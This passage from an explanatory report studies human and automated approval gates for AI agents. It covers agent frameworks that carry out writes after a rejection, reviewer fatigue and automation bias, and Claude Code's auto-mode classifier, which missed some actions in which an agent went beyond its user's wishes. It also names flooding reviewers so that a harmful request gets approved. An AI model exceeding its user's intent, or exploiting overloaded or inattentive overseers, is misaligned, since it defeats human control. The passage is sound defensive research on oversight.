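| Agno | A transfer went ahead after its condition had failed. | 4 of 4 cases with each model |
| n8n | The workflow acted after "Reject". | 4 of 59 |

The models' seven failures had several causes. In one, the agent cancelled an order, then asked again about another cancellation the customer had already approved. In another, it found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm, which may have been right. A larger set of 3,300 approvals had a similar failure rate, about 2%.

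CrewAI's failures came from how it restarts work after a pause. It saved the approval, but in workflows with parallel or branching steps it could lose track of which step was waiting for that approval. After Deng and colleagues repaired this code, all 672 approved steps finished. The 50% failure rate doesn't predict how often CrewAI fails in normal use, because it reflects their choice of test conditions, which repeated the same 42 proposals many times.

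Google ADK lost an approval only when the customer's two answers arrived in one reply. If they arrived separately, both cancellations went through. In Agno, the customer approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then left too little in the account to meet that condition, but Agno made the transfer anyway. When a customer withdrew one transfer and approved another in a new message, Agno could carry out the old transfer before it processed the message. A withdrawal therefore has to cancel the stored approval.

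Of the four n8n workflows that acted after a rejection, three never checked the reviewer's answer. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". Anyone checking only for the presence of an approval step would have passed all four. Deng and colleagues chose workflows that were easy to interpret and tested only 59, so the true rate of acting after a rejection among similar workflows could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 16%.

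### A paired test for any gate

A team can run the same kind of test on its own gate. It needs a typical write, a saved starting state, and a copy of the production system with test data. Someone runs the write from that state and approves it, then restores the state, runs the write again and rejects it. After each run, they check the records directly. The table adds some variations for the failures described above.

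| Test | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Approve the change. | The change, exactly once |
| Reject the change. | No change |
| Approve two changes in one reply. | Both changes |
| Approve one change and reject another in one reply. | Only the approved change |
| Restart the software between the approval and the write. | The change, exactly once |
| Alter the record between the approval and the write. | No approved change, and a new request for review |
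| Withdraw the approval before the write. | No change |
| Try to write with the agent's own credentials. | No change |

When a test fails, the team can trace the reviewer's decision through the logs to the first step that doesn't match it. If the agent never requested the approved write, the cause is probably the model or its prompt. If the agent requested it but the software never sent it to the ledger, the framework lost it. If the write went ahead after a rejection, the workflow probably doesn't use the reviewer's answer. Deng and colleagues also provide a toolkit that checks n8n workflows for this last fault.

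Software faults tend to appear every time, as in Google ADK, so a few runs of each test should reveal them. A model's occasional mistakes take many more runs to find. If an agent fails to finish 7 in 300 approved tasks, 30 test approvals will all succeed about half the time, and the team needs about 130 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

The company can catch the remaining cases by comparing the approval records with the ledger every day. An approval without a matching write means someone still has to do the work, and a write without a matching approval means something bypassed the gate.

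## Plan for reviewers who miss errors

Even if a gate shows the reviewer the exact write and records the decision correctly, a wrong posting will still enter the ledger if the reviewer approves it. In the running example, a person reviews the 117 postings that the check flags each day, 18 of which are wrong. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the flagged errors, the number of wrong postings that reach the ledger each day is

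*wrong postings* = 2 + 18 × (1 − *c*)

The 2 are the errors that the check didn't flag.

| Share of flagged errors the reviewer catches | Wrong postings that reach the ledger each day | Share of flagged postings the reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 84.6% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 85.4% |
| 60% | 9.2 | 90.8% |
| 0% | 20 | 100% |

The table assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct posting. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lets through about 32 more wrong postings in a five-day week than one who catches 95%. Their approval rates differ by only about five percentage points, so a manager who looks at approval rates could easily miss the problem.

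Research on warnings gives two main explanations for why reviewers miss errors. *Alert fatigue* is paying less attention to warnings after seeing many of them, especially irrelevant ones. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The two problems need different remedies, because a reviewer with only one posting to check isn't tired of warnings but may still trust the agent too much.

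### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue

Most of the evidence on ignored warnings comes from hospital software that alerts clinicians to allergies, drug interactions and other risks when they order a drug. Researchers often say that clinicians override 49–96% of these alerts. That range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues, reprinted in her *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009). Only nine of the 17 papers in the review gave numbers on overriding. Most of these nine came from the United States, and the newest were from 2004.

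Clinicians at one hospital overrode only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses, an important exception to the range. They overrode 53% of warnings about less serious overdoses and 93% of those about minor drug interactions, so they were evidently reading at least some of the warnings.

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies, several of which reported override rates below 60% for drug-interaction alerts. Some later papers simplify the evidence. For example, Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) write in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* that override rates for these alerts consistently exceed 90%.

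Poly and colleagues also looked at whether the overrides were appropriate. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors had compared overrides with patients' charts and clinical guidelines, and the share they considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In one study of outpatients, the override rate was a poor guide to whether overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

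Even clinicians who override most of their alerts may usually be right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The sample was eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Of these 496 overrides, 68% were appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

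These judgments may be too generous. Clinicians often gave "will monitor" as their reason, and Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed that the monitoring took place. But the judgments seem to reflect real danger. In one intensive care study, actual or potential harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

The same caution applies to coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's newer post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only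 3% of its permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different one.

A better sign of inattention is an approval rate that stays the same when the risk changes. Masud and colleagues found that clinicians overrode allergy alerts at a uniform rate, which could be such a sign, although the clinicians may not have known which patients had already received the drug. A company could compare approval rates for invoices flagged for duplicate numbers, which are often real errors, and invoices flagged for unusual amounts, which rarely are. If the rates are the same, reviewers probably aren't reading the flags.

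### Too many warnings, or too many useless ones

Reviewers can get too many warnings to read, as did the Citigroup trader who overrode 711 of them in 2022. But it's often unclear whether people ignore warnings because there are so many or because so few are useful. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts. If they become desensitised, they should respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less.

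The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City between 2010 and mid-2013. They received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. More than a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily, which is evidence against desensitisation, although only 46 clinicians contributed to that part of the analysis.

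The results for drug alerts were less clear. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further. The study also compared clinicians without changing the alerts they received, so it can't establish that repetition caused the lower acceptance. A clinician who declined a reminder once may have had the same good reason to decline it again.

Other research supports the idea that people dismiss familiar warnings. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of a clinician accepting a drug-interaction alert were about 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. Again, many of these overrides may have been correct. A survey in van der Sijs's review provides stronger evidence of inattention, since 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

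There is also some evidence for desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Van der Sijs describes another study in which override rates for some allergy alerts rose from about half to three quarters over five years. The clinicians may have become used to the alerts, or the alerts may have become less relevant.

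Repeated flags are a sensible place to start for the invoice gate. Suppose the check flags the company's rent every month because it is larger than most invoices. Once a reviewer confirms the amount, the check could skip that flag for the next few months, as long as the amount and bank account stay the same. The other checks, including the one for duplicates, would still run.

People who find a gate tiresome may also turn it off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts disabled. These users don't appear in the approval rate, so a company should also track how many writes bypass the gate.

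### Trusting a machine that is usually right

At most approval gates, the reviewer sees the agent's answer before forming an opinion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested what happens when that answer is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how likely cancer is. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

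| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each difference may come from the right suggestions helping. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the system was simulated, the ratings had no consequences for patients, and 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a real system would make. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can follow wrong advice, but it doesn't show how often they would do so at work.

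*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the missing comparison, because its nine readers saw the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated it normal in 19 of 30 either way. Expertise therefore seems to give reviewers some protection, but the groups were small, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

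A missing warning can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A "passed all checks" label on a change to a supplier's bank account could have a similar effect, so the label should list exactly what the checks compared.

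People also defer to other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. If a write needs two approvals, the second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

Relying on a machine is sometimes right. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with standard screening by two readers. In the running example, a reviewer who always sides with the agent over the check's flag is right about 85% of the time. Being right so often reinforces the habit, even though it lets through every error the check flagged.

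### Errors that rarely appear

In visual search experiments, people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, missed it more often when it rarely appeared. A reviewer who has seen only correct postings all morning has a similar reason to expect the next one to be correct, although approving postings isn't purely a visual task.

Tests with many errors may make reviewers look more careful than they are in daily work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms from a group in which half the women had cancer, whereas standard screening in the Swedish trial found cancer in one woman out of 200.

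An Anthropic experiment came closer to the conditions at a gate. The company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

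The decline could be due to tiredness, a habit of clicking "approve", or a growing belief that dangerous commands don't occur, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so professionals protecting their own data might do better. But the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a freight charge in the wrong account looks much like a correct posting. If the invoice reviewers caught only 13.6% of the flagged errors, 17.6 of the 20 wrong postings would reach the ledger each day.

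Postings flagged by a good check are much more likely to be wrong than postings overall, so errors are less rare among the postings the reviewer reads. Reducing false alarms makes errors less rare still, and it gives the reviewer fewer postings to read and more reason to read each one.

### Measure reviewers with planted errors

A company can test its reviewers the same way it tests its checks, by planting known errors. Anthropic planted one command per tester, which was enough to measure the group but not any one person.

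To assess one reviewer, a company could plant 20 incorrect postings and require the reviewer to catch at least 17. If each catch is independent, someone who catches 95% of errors will pass about 98% of the time, and someone who catches 60% will pass less than 2% of the time. At four minutes each, the 20 postings take 80 minutes to review, which the company can spread over several weeks. The company should also count wrongly rejected postings, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

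The planted errors should resemble mistakes the agent has made, such as a misread total or a charge in the wrong account. If they are too obvious, the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors but not which postings contain them.

A planted error must never take effect. In Anthropic's experiment, the software changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command didn't run it. At the invoice gate, the software can give each planted posting an identifier that the ledger always rejects. The software also has to exclude these postings from the breaker's counts and from the daily comparison of approvals with the ledger.

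Planted errors might also make reviewers more attentive. Adding six a day to the invoice queue would raise the share of wrong postings that reviewers see from 15% to about 20% and take 24 minutes of their time. However, the experiment measured attention but did not test whether planted errors improve it, so a company should treat them mainly as a measurement.

### Remedies with weaker evidence

**Reviewers should see the difference and the source.** The side-by-side view already needed for approval may also help reviewers notice errors. Sánchez suggests that AI helps clinicians more when they can easily check what it tells them, as when it marks a spot on an image, but describes this as an untested hypothesis. Explanations are a poor substitute for the source because a persuasive one can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

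Anthropic found something similar with an automated reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model decides whether an action may proceed. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary or tool results. Anthropic removed the commentary so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the classifier performed worse when it could see both the commentary and the tool results. The finding may not apply to people, but a reviewer's screen could easily show the invoice first and the agent's explanation only on request.

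**Requiring a reason.** Van der Sijs supports asking clinicians why they override an alert, because this makes them reconsider and tells pharmacists what they were thinking. But many clinicians give no useful answer. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website, reports that 53% of clinicians in one study gave no clinical justification. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of alerts, and that the records contained no reason for 37.7%.

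A specific question at the approval gate may work better than a general one. For example, the gate could require the reviewer to type the total from the invoice before approving a posting. A reviewer can choose "checked, looks correct" from a menu without looking at the invoice, but has to open it to find the total.

Rotating reviewers through shorter shifts might help, since testers' performance in Anthropic's experiment declined during long sessions. But even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so rotation alone wouldn't solve the problem. Rotation may also help reviewers keep their skills if they spend some of their time entering invoices by hand. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before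 they began using it and 22.4% afterwards. They may have lost skill by relying on AI, as reviewers might if they never enter invoices themselves, but a change in patients could also explain the decline.

**Reviewers could give their own answer before they see the agent's**, so that they can't copy it. For a change of bank account, the reviewer could type the new number from the supplier's letter, and the software could compare it with the agent's. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult an AI, but cites no trial that tests this. For invoices, answering first would mean redoing much of the agent's work, so it makes more sense for a few high-risk writes than for all 117 flags.

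**Teach people about the bias.** In a Radiological Society of North America article, Dratsch suggests explaining how the system reasons, showing the probability of each answer and making users feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment didn't test these ideas. Training alone doesn't prevent the problem. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given advice without planted errors. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

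**Adding an automated reviewer** may help catch errors that people miss. Anthropic gave auto mode the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the human testers, and it blocked 937. People blocked only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone. Anthropic published this result to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

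Auto mode has also done less well on real cases. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For the invoice agent, an automated reviewer could shorten the queue, but people would still have to approve writes such as changes to bank accounts.

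### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

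These duties would have applied from August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An agent that only posts supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk, but software that recommends treatment may well be.

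Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer should catch. An organisation could respond to its clause on automation bias with a training course and an on-screen warning, but the trial with 44 physicians suggests that awareness isn't enough. Testing reviewers with planted errors would give better evidence that they can oversee the system effectively.

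## Decide how much to send to people, and staff for it

Reviewers can miss errors, so the number of reviews can overstate how well records are protected. Each review also delays the writes waiting behind it. A team therefore has to decide which writes are worth a person's time and employ enough reviewers to check them in time for their decisions to matter.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

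*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the write is wrong, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss if a wrong write takes effect, and *R* is the cost of the review, including any delay. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so a four-minute review costs $4. If a wrong posting costs the company $500 and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 4 / (0.6 × 500), or about 1.3%.

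In the running example, about 15% of flagged postings are wrong, so reviewing one prevents an average loss of $46. Only about 0.1% of unflagged postings are wrong, so reviewing one would prevent an average loss of 32 cents. Without the check, reviewing every posting would prevent an average loss of $3 per review, which is less than a review costs. The gate makes financial sense only because the check selects which postings the reviewer reads.

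The cut-off depends heavily on the catch rate and the loss. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the cut-off would rise to 5.9%. With the original 60% catch rate, the cut-off falls to about 1 in 7,500 for a change of bank account that could send $50,000 to the wrong place, so a person should review every such change. The rule doesn't work for harms that nobody can put a dollar value on, such as an allergy missing from a patient's chart, so those writes should always stay in the approval tier.

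Microsoft similarly said in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The rule can also help set how long a review should take. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute catches a fixed share of the errors left to find. If four minutes catch 60% of errors and a minute costs $1, a flagged posting should get about twelve and a half minutes, which would catch about 94%. Reviewing all 117 flags this way would take just over three reviewers a full working day. The estimate depends on that assumption, and Bartolucci and Vivo allow for some errors that no amount of review will reveal.

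### One reviewer and 117 flags

At four minutes each, the 117 daily reviews take 468 of one reviewer's 480 minutes. Flags arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others, so queues form, and a reviewer with only 12 spare minutes a day takes a very long time to clear them.

The simplest queueing model gives the average time from a flag to a decision:

*time* = 1 / (*reviews possible per hour* − *flags per hour*)

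The reviewer can do 15 reviews an hour and receives 14.625 flags, so the average is 1 / 0.375 hours, or 2 hours 40 minutes. With more than one reviewer, a flag has to wait only if all of them are busy. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling agents, uses the standard formula for this case:

*wait before the review* = *chance that all reviewers are busy* / (*reviews possible per hour* − *flags per hour*)

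With two reviewers, the chance that an item has to wait is 32%, and the average wait is 0.32 / (30 − 14.625) hours, or a little over a minute. Adding the four-minute review brings the average total to about five minutes. The second reviewer makes such a large difference because the team's spare time rises from 12 minutes a day to more than eight hours.

| Flags a day | Share of one reviewer's day | Average time to a decision, one reviewer | Average time to a decision, two reviewers |
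|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 96 | 80% | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 117 | 97.5% | 2 hours 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | grows without limit | 5 minutes |

In the table, going from 80% busy to 90% busy doubles the time to a decision. *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) observes that managers often think 90% is only a little worse than 80%.

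The model assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short but a few are long, and that reviewers never take a break. More regular work would shorten the queue. If every review took exactly four minutes, a formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use gives an average of 82 minutes instead of 160. But invoices from one supplier often arrive together, which lengthens the queue, and a half-hour lunch break leaves too little time in the day for the 468 minutes of work.

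Reviewers may also have to correct the errors they miss. At a 60% catch rate, 9.2 wrong postings reach the ledger each day. If each one later takes the reviewer 20 minutes to correct, that adds about three hours of work a day to a schedule with 12 minutes to spare.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that this rework can lengthen a queue even when AI saves time on the average task. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand and 51 minutes with AI, but the times with AI vary much more because some tasks return for correction. Tasks wait longer with AI until more than about 0.76 arrive per hour, when staff working by hand would be close to overloaded. Above that rate, AI shortens the wait.

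These calculations use chosen values. Bartolucci and Vivo cite workplace research finding that AI speeds up individual work but adds to the load on later stages, and that workers overstate their own gains. None of this gives a review time for ledger postings or chart updates, so a company has to time its own reviewers and include the time spent on corrections.

### Why a single day never reaches the average

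The 2 hours 40 minutes is a long-run average, and a queue this close to capacity takes a long time to approach it. *Stochastic Properties of Waiting Lines* derives how a queue's length and settling time depend on spare capacity. Cutting spare capacity from 20% to 2.5% makes the queue roughly eight times as long and its settling time roughly 64 times as long. For the invoice reviewer, settling would take hundreds of working hours.

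*An Empirical Investigation of the Transient Behavior of Stationary Queueing Systems* found, by solving the equations numerically, that the number of flags waiting at the start matters more over a short period. If the reviewer starts the day with no flags waiting, the average time to a decision that day is about half an hour. For the last flags of the day it is about 45 minutes, and about ten flags are left over in the evening. If someone clears those ten before going home, the next day starts with an empty queue. Otherwise, each morning tends to start with a longer queue than the last, and the delay gradually rises towards the long-run average.

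According to *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017), long-run formulas can be unsuitable for planning capacity over a limited period. One reviewer could just about handle the invoice flags by working overtime, but the number of flags varies from day to day. On more than a third of days there would be over 120 flags, which is more than eight hours of work, not counting breaks.

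### What a late approval does to the record

The record can change or be used while a proposal waits. Suppose the agent proposes a new bank account for a supplier at 10:00, the company pays its suppliers at noon, and the reviewer approves the change at 12:40. The approval is correct, but the payment has already gone to the old account.

A delay can also create more work, because the version check sends a proposal back to the queue if the record has changed during the wait. Waiting uses up the time before an approval expires, too. If an approval lasts four hours from when the software reads the account balance, a wait of 2 hours 40 minutes leaves only 80 minutes.

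*SARC* calls the time in which people can still undo an action without extra cost its *reversibility window*, and treats any slower approval as too late. In its example, the software refuses a purchase order of €50,000 or more if nobody decides on it within ten minutes. In the long-run model, with one reviewer for the 117 invoice flags, about 94% of decisions would miss a ten-minute limit. With two reviewers, about 15% would still miss it, partly because some reviews take longer than ten minutes even without a wait.

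Refusing late requests keeps unreviewed writes out of the ledger, but the supplier may go unpaid, and the queue grows if the agent resubmits the request. If the queue is regularly too slow, *SARC* recommends adding reviewers, changing the rule that sends writes to them, or blocking that kind of write.

### Reviewers check less when the queue is long

When other flags are waiting, a review costs the company more than the reviewer's time because it delays every review behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise earlier research for treating the cost of asking a person as fixed despite this delay. If the invoice reviewer is busy all day, one extra review at the start of the day delays 117 others by four minutes each, or almost eight hours in total. If an hour's delay to one posting costs the company 50 cents, the extra review costs about $8 instead of $4, and the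 cut-off doubles to 2.6%.

Wang and Rachev conclude that the cut-off should rise as the queue grows and fall when the AI becomes less reliable. The queue can grow just as the AI becomes less reliable, because an agent that starts making mistakes also produces more flags. They prove that if workload and unreliability are high enough together, no cut-off can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. The invoice agent would pass that point if it misread a common layout and produced 800 flags a day, so the circuit breaker would have to stop it.

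In one calculation, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common and worked out how a reviewer who wanted to keep the queue moving would respond. The reviewer went from skipping drafts with less than an 11% chance of error to skipping those with less than a 33% chance. The reviewer skipped more because there was too much to review, not because of fatigue or carelessness.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also examines failures in which oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. A company can guard against this by setting the cut-off itself instead of leaving it to whoever is reviewing the queue. It can also make the breaker trip when the oldest flag has waited too long, such as an hour, so that the agent stops adding work that nobody has time to read.

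### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse with every review, sending them everything could be less safe than sending them a selection. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested this in a simulation using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Most were deliberately hard to judge, such as installing an unfamiliar package. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block.

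Before simulating fatigue, Turan measured how much reviewers disagree about which actions are risky. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. The majority verdict matched Turan's label 74% of the time, so the labels behind the rest of the results are open to dispute.

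A guard program then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the others. Actions below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. The guard could stop every dangerous action in these cases only by sending almost all the safe ones to the reviewer too.

The simulated reviewer was perfect at first and then got worse:

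*reliability* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. With *C* at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the share of actions that should go to this reviewer.

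| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest share of actions to send to a reviewer was 64–72% across the three cases. When fewer were sent, the guard let too many dangerous actions through without review. Sending more tired the reviewer and caused more misses than the extra reviews prevented.

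**Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it**, and says the result follows directly from it. The curve doesn't include recovery after a break or a night's sleep. Anthropic's testers also got worse during a session, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, when Turan's reviewer catches everything.

The 64–72% figure doesn't apply to a ledger either, because two thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, compared with 1% of the invoice agent's postings. The study is still a reason not to assume that more reviews always make the records safer. A company can check by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in the day.

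If Turan's curve held for the invoice reviewers, with *C* at 50, one person reviewing 117 flags would catch about 68% of the errors, while two people splitting them would catch about 99%. Tired reviewers are also a security risk, because attackers could flood them with requests so that they approve a harmful one.

### Four ways to send fewer writes

The table compares four ways to cut the number of reviews in the running example, assuming that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see.

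| Method | Reviews a day | Wrong postings that reach the ledger each day |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 117 | 9.2 |
| A sharper check, which flags 1% of correct postings instead of 5% | 38 | 9.2 |
| Batches of five flags, with one posting examined and one decision for all five | 23 | 9.2 if all five share the same fault, 16.5 if errors are scattered |
| A random tenth of the low-value half of the flags, and all the others | 64 | 14 |
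| No review for 50 flags a day from suppliers with a good record | 67 | up to 9.6, until something changes |

**A sharper check**, which raises fewer false alarms but catches just as many wrong postings, is the best option if the team can build one. The risk is that a change meant to reduce false alarms may also cause the check to miss more wrong postings. If its detection rate fell from 90% to 80%, about 10.4 wrong postings would reach the ledger each day instead of 9.2.

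*SARC* suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules so that it proposes fewer writes that break them. This reduces the number of requests but can't replace the check, because the agent may misjudge whether a rule applies.

**Batching** works when one fact settles every case. If a supplier has changed its form and five invoices have the same misread total, the reviewer can check one and know how to handle all five. It works badly for unrelated flags. With 15% of flagged postings wrong, 57% of random batches of five contain at least one error, and a reviewer who examines only one posting from such a batch usually picks a correct one. Batches also add delay, because the first flag has to wait for the others.

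Random sampling suits writes where an error would cost little. By the cost rule, reviewing a flagged posting isn't worthwhile if an error would cost less than about $43. If half the flagged postings fall below that amount, the company can review one in ten of them and let the rest through. The ledger will then contain about five more small errors a day that a reviewer would have caught. The sample still shows whether these errors are becoming more common, as long as the software chooses it at random so that reviewers can't pick the easy ones.

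Reviewers should also check a few unflagged postings, although the cost rule would reject them. A sample of 20 a day would contain an error only about once in nine weeks, so reviewing it prevents almost no errors. But if three errors turn up in a week, the check has probably stopped working properly.

**Earning autonomy by record** lets the agent make a kind of write without review once reviewers have approved enough writes of that kind. Turan suggests using the decision log to find candidates, and says the operator should agree to each exemption and be able to withdraw it. The log can be misleading, because a reviewer who approves everything gives the agent a perfect record.

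The agent also needs about 224 correct postings in a row to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below the 1.3% cut-off. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the agent needs about 373 approvals in a row, or 25 hours of review. A supplier that sends two invoices a day would take about nine months to send that many.

A good record is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform after a change. If the supplier introduces a new form the next day and the agent misreads it, the invoices will go through without review even when the check flags them. The agent should lose its autonomy automatically when the model, its instructions or the supplier's form changes, or when the random sample finds a serious error. Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to narrow an agent's permissions again.

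A company can combine these methods with more staff. *SARC* argues that an overloaded team gains more from halving the number of requests than from adding reviewers. On delay alone, the running example doesn't support this. Halving the flags would cut the average delay to about eight minutes with one reviewer, while adding a second reviewer would cut it to about five with the flags still at 117. The second reviewer costs $480 a day, slightly less than the loss from one wrong posting, so the salary pays for itself if two unhurried reviewers catch one more error a day than a single rushed one.

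## Healthcare: orders, patient messages, notes and prescriptions

A late approval in a hospital can leave a patient without a drug they need, whereas in a ledger it usually costs money. A randomised trial of a very effective block on prescriptions ended early for that reason. Clinicians placed all the orders in that trial, but the same kind of block could apply to orders that an AI agent proposes.

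### A block that worked and delayed treatment

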